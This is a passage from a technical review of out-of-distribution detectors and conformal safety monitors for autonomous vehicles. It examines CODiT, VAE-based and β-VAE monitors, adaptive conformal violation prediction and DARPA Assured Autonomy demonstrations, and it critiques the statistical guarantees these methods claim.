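CODiT transforms the window of frames by playing it at double speed, shuffling it, reversing it, reversing only its second half, or leaving it unchanged. A network trained on normal driving estimates which of the five was applied, and its error is the nonconformity score. If the camera has frozen, shuffling or reversing the window changes nothing, so the network can only guess.

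CODiT repeats this for n randomly chosen transformations. Unlike iDECODe, it computes a separate p-value for each, using a different set of calibration windows each time, and combines them with Fisher's method:

combined p-value = t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!)

where t is the product of the n p-values and L = −log t. Five p-values of 0.5 give 0.73, and five p-values of 0.1 give about 0.011. A window can therefore trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.05 even if no single p-value is below it.

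The conference version, *CODiT* (2023), lists the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA among its funders. Both agencies also supported Pennsylvania's Assured Autonomy contract, and the university's project page names four of CODiT's authors as team members. CODiT very likely came out of the program, though DARPA also funds other machine learning work.

### Driving tests

Kaur and colleagues recorded simulated drives in clear daytime weather, using 20 for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. They made the OOD drives by using image-editing software to add gradually worsening weather or darkness to the 27 test drives. They ran CODiT with n = 20, and ran three earlier detectors on the same drives: Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE monitor, Vanderbilt's latent-variable detector, and Feng and colleagues' motion detector.

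Each cell gives the AUROC, then the percentage of OOD windows caught. The results table gives these percentages at a threshold that keeps 90% of normal windows, but the figure in the text is 95%.

| Condition | Vanderbilt VAE | Vanderbilt latent-variable | Feng and colleagues | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 / 2.3 | 41.0 / 2.8 | 86.1 / 28.0 | 99.7 / 98.1 |
| Snow | 53.2 / 0 | 97.5 / 99.7 | 95.9 / 78.2 | 96.7 / 86.5 |
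| Night | 50.9 / 1.8 | 95.6 / 71.9 | 75.1 / 0.4 | 98.9 / 94.6 |

CODiT was the best detector in fog and darkness and second best in snow. In fog it flagged the first OOD window of every drive, while the VAE monitor took 33 windows on average.

The VAE monitor's results are close to chance, although it missed none of the 92 heavy-rain episodes in most of Cai and Koutsoukos's own comparisons. Feng and colleagues had also found it weak on some artificial weather, so part of the gap may reflect a real weakness, but part may come from the settings. Kaur and colleagues describe adding up its evidence within each window of 16 frames, and in the braking test its alarms took 18 or more frames on average at most settings. They also don't report the value of δ, the amount of strangeness the monitor allows per frame. If δ was too high for the new drives, the running sum would have stayed at zero for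 both clear and foggy windows, giving an AUROC near 50%.

The artificial weather may also have helped CODiT. The editing software works on individual images. If it drew the fog anew for each frame, the fog would flicker, unlike real fog, and this could make the order of the frames harder to estimate. A test on real fog would settle whether the artificial weather helped.

CODiT also beat Feng and colleagues' detector on frozen-camera sequences and on real video of drifting cars. On the drifting videos with n = 5, its AUROC was between about 85% and 88% with three transformations and 90.8% with all five. CODiT also works on data other than video. On windows of 16 strides, it distinguished the walking patterns of patients with neurodegenerative diseases from those of healthy people with an AUROC of 83.9%, against 76.2% for a simpler method, though it did worse than the simpler method for one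 of the three diseases.

Each estimate took about 3 milliseconds, so making 20 one after another takes about 60 milliseconds. That is slightly too slow for a camera with 20 frames a second.

### Does CODiT's guarantee hold?

Kaur and colleagues state that the chance of a false alarm on a normal window is no higher than the chosen threshold. They treat the n p-values as independent in their proof because CODiT draws the transformations and calibration windows independently. But all n p-values come from the same window, so an unusual junction can make them all small at once, as a road sign can with Vanderbilt's VAE monitor. CODiT also applies some transformations to the same window more than once, because it draws 20 times from a set of five.

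In the extreme case where all the p-values are identical, a 5% threshold would produce false alarms on about 16% of normal windows at n = 5 and about 25% at n = 20. The actual dependence must be weaker. In tests on the drifting and simulated drives with n = 5, the average false alarm rate was close to the threshold. No such test was reported for n = 20, the setting used for the driving results.

Adding the errors first, as iDECODe does, would restore the guarantee for a single window. But the proof requires independent calibration windows, so CODiT takes only one from each recorded drive. With 13 drives, a single p-value can't be smaller than 1/14, or about 0.07, so a monitor with a 5% threshold would never raise an alarm. Recording more drives would fix this. For the false alarm tests, Kaur and colleagues instead used every overlapping window from their calibration drives, about 860 in one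 case and 2,800 in the other, but these windows are far from independent.

Overlap is also a problem during operation, because each 16-frame window shares 15 frames with the next. CODiT compares all these windows with the same calibration windows, but Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for a sequence would require a new calibration set for every window it tests, which they consider too slow.

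If the guarantee for a single window held, overlap between windows would not raise the average share of normal windows that CODiT flags, because that average doesn't depend on the windows being independent. But overlap would make false alarms cluster, and a 5% false-alarm rate per window is little help in estimating the chance of completing a whole drive without a false alarm.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), an extension of CODiT, addresses this by merging the results from all of a drive's windows into one test. One of its merging rules, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. This is valid however much the windows overlap, but it makes detection harder. In a drive of 100 windows, an alarm at the 5% level requires a window with a p-value below 0.0005. The extension still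 computes each window's p-value with Fisher's method, so the bound for the whole drive depends on the same independence assumption. The bound also applies to a single test and doesn't cover a monitor that repeats the test every time a new frame arrives.

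## Does an alarm mean that the vehicle is in danger?

An alarm does not always mean that the vehicle is in danger. Cai and Koutsoukos tested Vanderbilt's monitor on 105 simulated attacks against a self-driving car. The monitor flagged every attack, but only 69 of them made the car crash. The car's controller was a single network that turned camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. Each attack was a pair of black lines painted on the road at a right-hand bend, placed and angled to lead the car off course.

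The other 36 alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar inputs, because the training images came from roads without such lines. Some of those runs may still have been dangerous, since the car may have left its lane without crashing, and Cai and Koutsoukos count only crashes. They report no false alarm rate for unpainted roads in this experiment, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would also have scored 105 out of 105.

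An unfamiliar input endangers a vehicle only if the network produces a wrong output and the rest of the vehicle cannot compensate for the error. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that predictions for OOD inputs "may not have large errors". Vanderbilt's researchers responded by linking the detector more closely to the network it monitors. Some of Pennsylvania's researchers later proposed predicting safety violations directly.

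### Weighting pixels by their influence

A saliency map weights each pixel by how strongly it affects a network's output. Cai and Koutsoukos multiply the VAE's squared error at each pixel by this weight before adding up the errors. For SVDD, they multiply the image by the map and train a new SVDD network on the masked images. The speed limit sign that the VAE could not redraw then has less effect on the score, because the distance estimate hardly depends on it.

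In the braking test, saliency maps delayed the VAE's alarms by about four to five frames in most settings, and SVDD's by about one. At 97 km/h, the car travels roughly six metres during the VAE's added delay. The maps did not clearly reduce false alarms. Over six settings, total false alarms fell from four to three for the VAE and rose from four to five for SVDD.

Cai and Koutsoukos defend the delay by arguing that the distance error is still very small when the rain setting has just passed 20. That is plausible, since 20 is the limit of the training data, not the point where the network starts to fail. But a higher alarm threshold would also delay alarms, so the delay alone does not show that the maps make alarms track errors. A better test would compare the time of each alarm with the size of the distance error across all 92 OOD episodes.

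Taking the score's weights from the network being monitored is also risky. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian's pixels have little influence on its output, so they may have little effect on the weighted score too.

### Testing the input and output together

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) builds the distance estimate into the detector. The network, a VAE for regression, first predicts the distance to the car in front. This prediction then determines the expected distribution of the latent variables, whereas an ordinary VAE uses the same bell curve for every image. The score is still the reconstruction error. Optionally, layer-wise relevance propagation traces the predicted distance back through the network to find which pixels influenced it, and the detector weights each pixel's error by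 its influence.

*Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) defines four kinds of change to detect. The table gives the number of errors in 50 episodes, first without relevance weights and then with them.

| Type of shift | What changes | Braking test | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, but not the right output for each input | Rain setting of 30 to 100 | 0 / 3–4 | 0 / 0 |
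| Label (or target) | How often each output occurs, but not what it looks like | No training images from 15 to 45 metres | – | 11–14 / 2–3 |
| Label concept | What a given output looks like, but not how often it occurs | Car in front twice the normal size | 0 / 3–4 | 0 / 0 |
| Concept | The right output for a given input, but not the inputs | Not tested | – | – |

The rain test was easier than the earlier one because it skipped settings between 20 and 30. Relevance weights greatly reduced the misses for unfamiliar distances but also caused false alarms in 6–8% of normal episodes. Cai and colleagues noticed that the p-values fell towards the end of a normal stop. At that point the car in front fills more of the image, so more pixels count as relevant and the score rises.

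Adding the prediction gives the detector no new evidence about the road, because the network computes the prediction from the same image. Adding it can only help by producing a better score. This method therefore cannot detect concept shift, in which the right answers change but the distribution of images does not. The images and the network's predictions will look the same as they did in training.

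The 2021 paper reports no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. The 2022 paper found one on handwritten digits. With six digits as normal data and the other four as OOD, its method had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 72.3% for the older VAE. Both methods perfectly separated ordinary digits from coloured ones and from photographed house numbers.

A test on gearbox faults was less encouraging. When the load on the gearbox increased, the fault classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, but the detector could only partly distinguish the new data from normal data. The best AUROC Cai and colleagues obtained was 69.8%.

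### Naming what has changed

An alarm would be more useful if it identified the cause. If the cause were heavy rain, for example, a car could switch from its camera to radar. With support from Assured Autonomy, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) tried to identify causes in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*. Their detector looks for anomalies in the latent variables, like the Vanderbilt latent-variable detector in the CODiT comparison.

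A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the VAE's training objective by a number β greater than 1. This limits how much information the latent variables carry and can separate features of a scene, such as rain and brightness, into different variables. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose β = 1.4 and 30 latent variables. They grouped training scenes in which mainly the rain or mainly the brightness varied, and measured which variables responded most. They used five variables as the general detector. The one most sensitive to rain became the rain indicator, and another became the brightness indicator.

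During operation, the monitor uses the KL divergence of the chosen variables from a standard normal distribution as the nonconformity score. It then applies a martingale test over the last 20 frames and a cumulative sum to the resulting p-values. The monitor attributes a change to rain if both the general detector and the rain indicator raise an alarm, and to something else if only the general detector does.

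In simulated drives, the indicators correctly identified rain, brightness or both. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 97%. On a new road with familiar weather, the monitor identified that neither rain nor brightness was the cause with a reported precision of only 46%, compared with about 1% for the rival detectors. The printed formulas for precision and recall are swapped, so the 46% may be what most papers call recall.

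The features were also poorly separated. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured separation with the mutual information gap, which is 1 when a single latent variable carries all the information about each feature. Their best network scored 0.0018. The rain indicator had a measured sensitivity of 0.09 to rain and 0.07 to brightness, so it could easily confuse the two in less controlled scenes.

In a small test on real street images, the training scenes all contained both traffic and pedestrians, and the OOD scene lacked one or the other. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 images in the OOD scene. Its indicator for pedestrians raised an alarm on all but the first nine images, mainly because there were almost no pedestrians. A street without pedestrians differs from the training scenes, but it is probably safer to drive on.

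The simulated car handed control to the simulator's autopilot when an alarm went off. That autopilot steers with exact information about the simulated world, which a real car doesn't have. The test therefore shows that the handover works, but not that a real car would have a safe controller to take over.

### Predicting a violation instead

Lin and colleagues argue that OOD detection and safety monitoring are separate goals. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the motion became very unlike anything in training, yet the network kept the pole upright. Changes in mass had little effect on average, but stronger gravity and certain pole lengths caused failures. An OOD detector would have raised alarms in many of the safe runs.

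Their alternative monitor starts from a safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from every obstacle. It uses the vehicle's last five states to predict the next five and computes a robustness value:

robustness = smallest predicted distance to any obstacle − required distance

A negative robustness value means the monitor predicts a violation. Predictions can be too optimistic, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever the value is below a safety margin. If the margin is 0.25 metres, a predicted clearance of 0.2 metres beyond the required distance triggers an alarm.

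Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin. The monitor later compares each prediction with what happened and records how much it overestimated the robustness value. The margin is the (1 − q) quantile of these past overestimates. After each step, q changes:

new q = q + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

where e is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. An excess lowers q by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and any other step raises q by 0.0005. The two balance when one overestimate in ten exceeds the margin.

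This feedback requires no assumption about the data's distribution, so the guarantee still holds when the distribution changes. With these settings, the average probability over T steps that an overestimate stays within the margin is at least 0.9 − 21/T, which is 79.5% for a run of 200 steps. If the monitor raises no alarm during the run, the same bound applies to the average probability that the vehicle meets its safety requirement.

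The bound guarantees little about crashes. If a 200-step run ends in a collision, the five-step requirement fails for only about five steps, or 2.5% of the run. The bound would therefore hold even if every run ended in a crash with no alarm beforehand. A poor predictor can also satisfy the bound if its margins are so wide that it raises many false alarms.

Lin and colleagues ran two simulations. In one, a small car drove around a square corridor using a laser range finder, and the team removed some of the range finder's 21 rays or added noise. In the other, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track encountered up to five. Recall is the percentage of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the percentage of alarms that were followed by a violation.

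| Condition | Measure | No margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Recall | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| | Precision | 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Strong noise | Recall | 79 | 96 | 98 |
| | Precision | 97 | 61 | 79 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Recall | 82 | 97 | 98 |
| | Precision | 71 | 54 | 59 |

For the last column, the monitor saved cases it had predicted badly, trained extra predictors on them and chose the most suitable predictor as it ran. Lin and colleagues did this separately for each condition, so these figures describe a monitor that has already learned from the disturbance. The middle column better indicates how the monitor would perform when it first meets a disturbance. In that column, it missed 44% of violations when five rays were missing. With retraining, alarms came almost five steps before a violation on average, close to the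 maximum of five.

Monitoring safety directly also produces unnecessary alarms. On the crowded track, about four in ten alarms came without a violation. Lin and colleagues compared their monitor with other ways of setting the margin, but not with an OOD detector in either car simulation. The evidence that their monitor is a better choice than an OOD detector therefore comes mainly from the pole experiment.

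The monitor also relies on error-free data about the map, the obstacles and the vehicle's own state. When Lin and colleagues corrupted the car's range finder, the monitor still received the car's true position. But when the braking system failed in heavy rain, the distance estimate itself was badly wrong. A monitor using that estimate could predict a safe stop until the collision, and it could not correct its margin without the true distance. An OOD detector that checks the camera images addresses this weakness, so the two kinds of monitor would work better together than either alone.

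The 2025 paper acknowledges a later DARPA contract, not Pennsylvania's Assured Autonomy one.

### What the program showed on vehicles

The program tested alarms on real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft that taxied on an airfield. When something obscured its camera or added noise to the images, the monitoring software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also detected an obstacle on the taxiway and steered the aircraft around it.

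The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. did this work with Boeing. They called the monitoring method an "eyes-closed" safety kernel. DARPA does not say how the method detected a bad image, and mentions neither a VAE nor conformal p-values, so the demonstration is not evidence for Vanderbilt's or Pennsylvania's detectors.

The fewer safe responses a vehicle has, the more important it is that an alarm indicates real danger. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely, so a false alarm causes little more than a delay. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway to avoid an accident may cause one.

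HRL Laboratories tested a monitor on a military off-road vehicle that measured how far the vehicle departed from a mathematical model of its behaviour. This is closer to checking the consequences of an error than to checking whether an image is unusual.

Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked on an undersea vehicle that had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. DARPA reports that the learned component greatly reduced the time and energy the mission needed. Vanderbilt contributed tools for designing, training and verifying such components. DARPA names no OOD detector on the vehicle and gives no detection or false alarm rates, so readers cannot tell from its account whether either team's detector worked under water.

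### What an alarm means to a safety engineer

Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as part of the safety (or assurance) case. A detector helps show when the vehicle has left the operating conditions that the case covers.

On this view, an alarm means that the evidence for the vehicle's safety may no longer apply. This is a weaker claim than saying that the vehicle is in danger, but it can still justify caution. In the 36 painted-line runs without a crash, the controller's training gave no reason to expect that the car would get round the bend. Hodge and colleagues also want engineers to plan before deployment how to respond to alarms, including what the vehicle should do at once and how to assess and fix the underlying problem.

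The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe either. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a network fails to learn because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. If the training images include that sign, a detector that compares new images with the training images will probably treat the sign as normal, even though the network misreads it.
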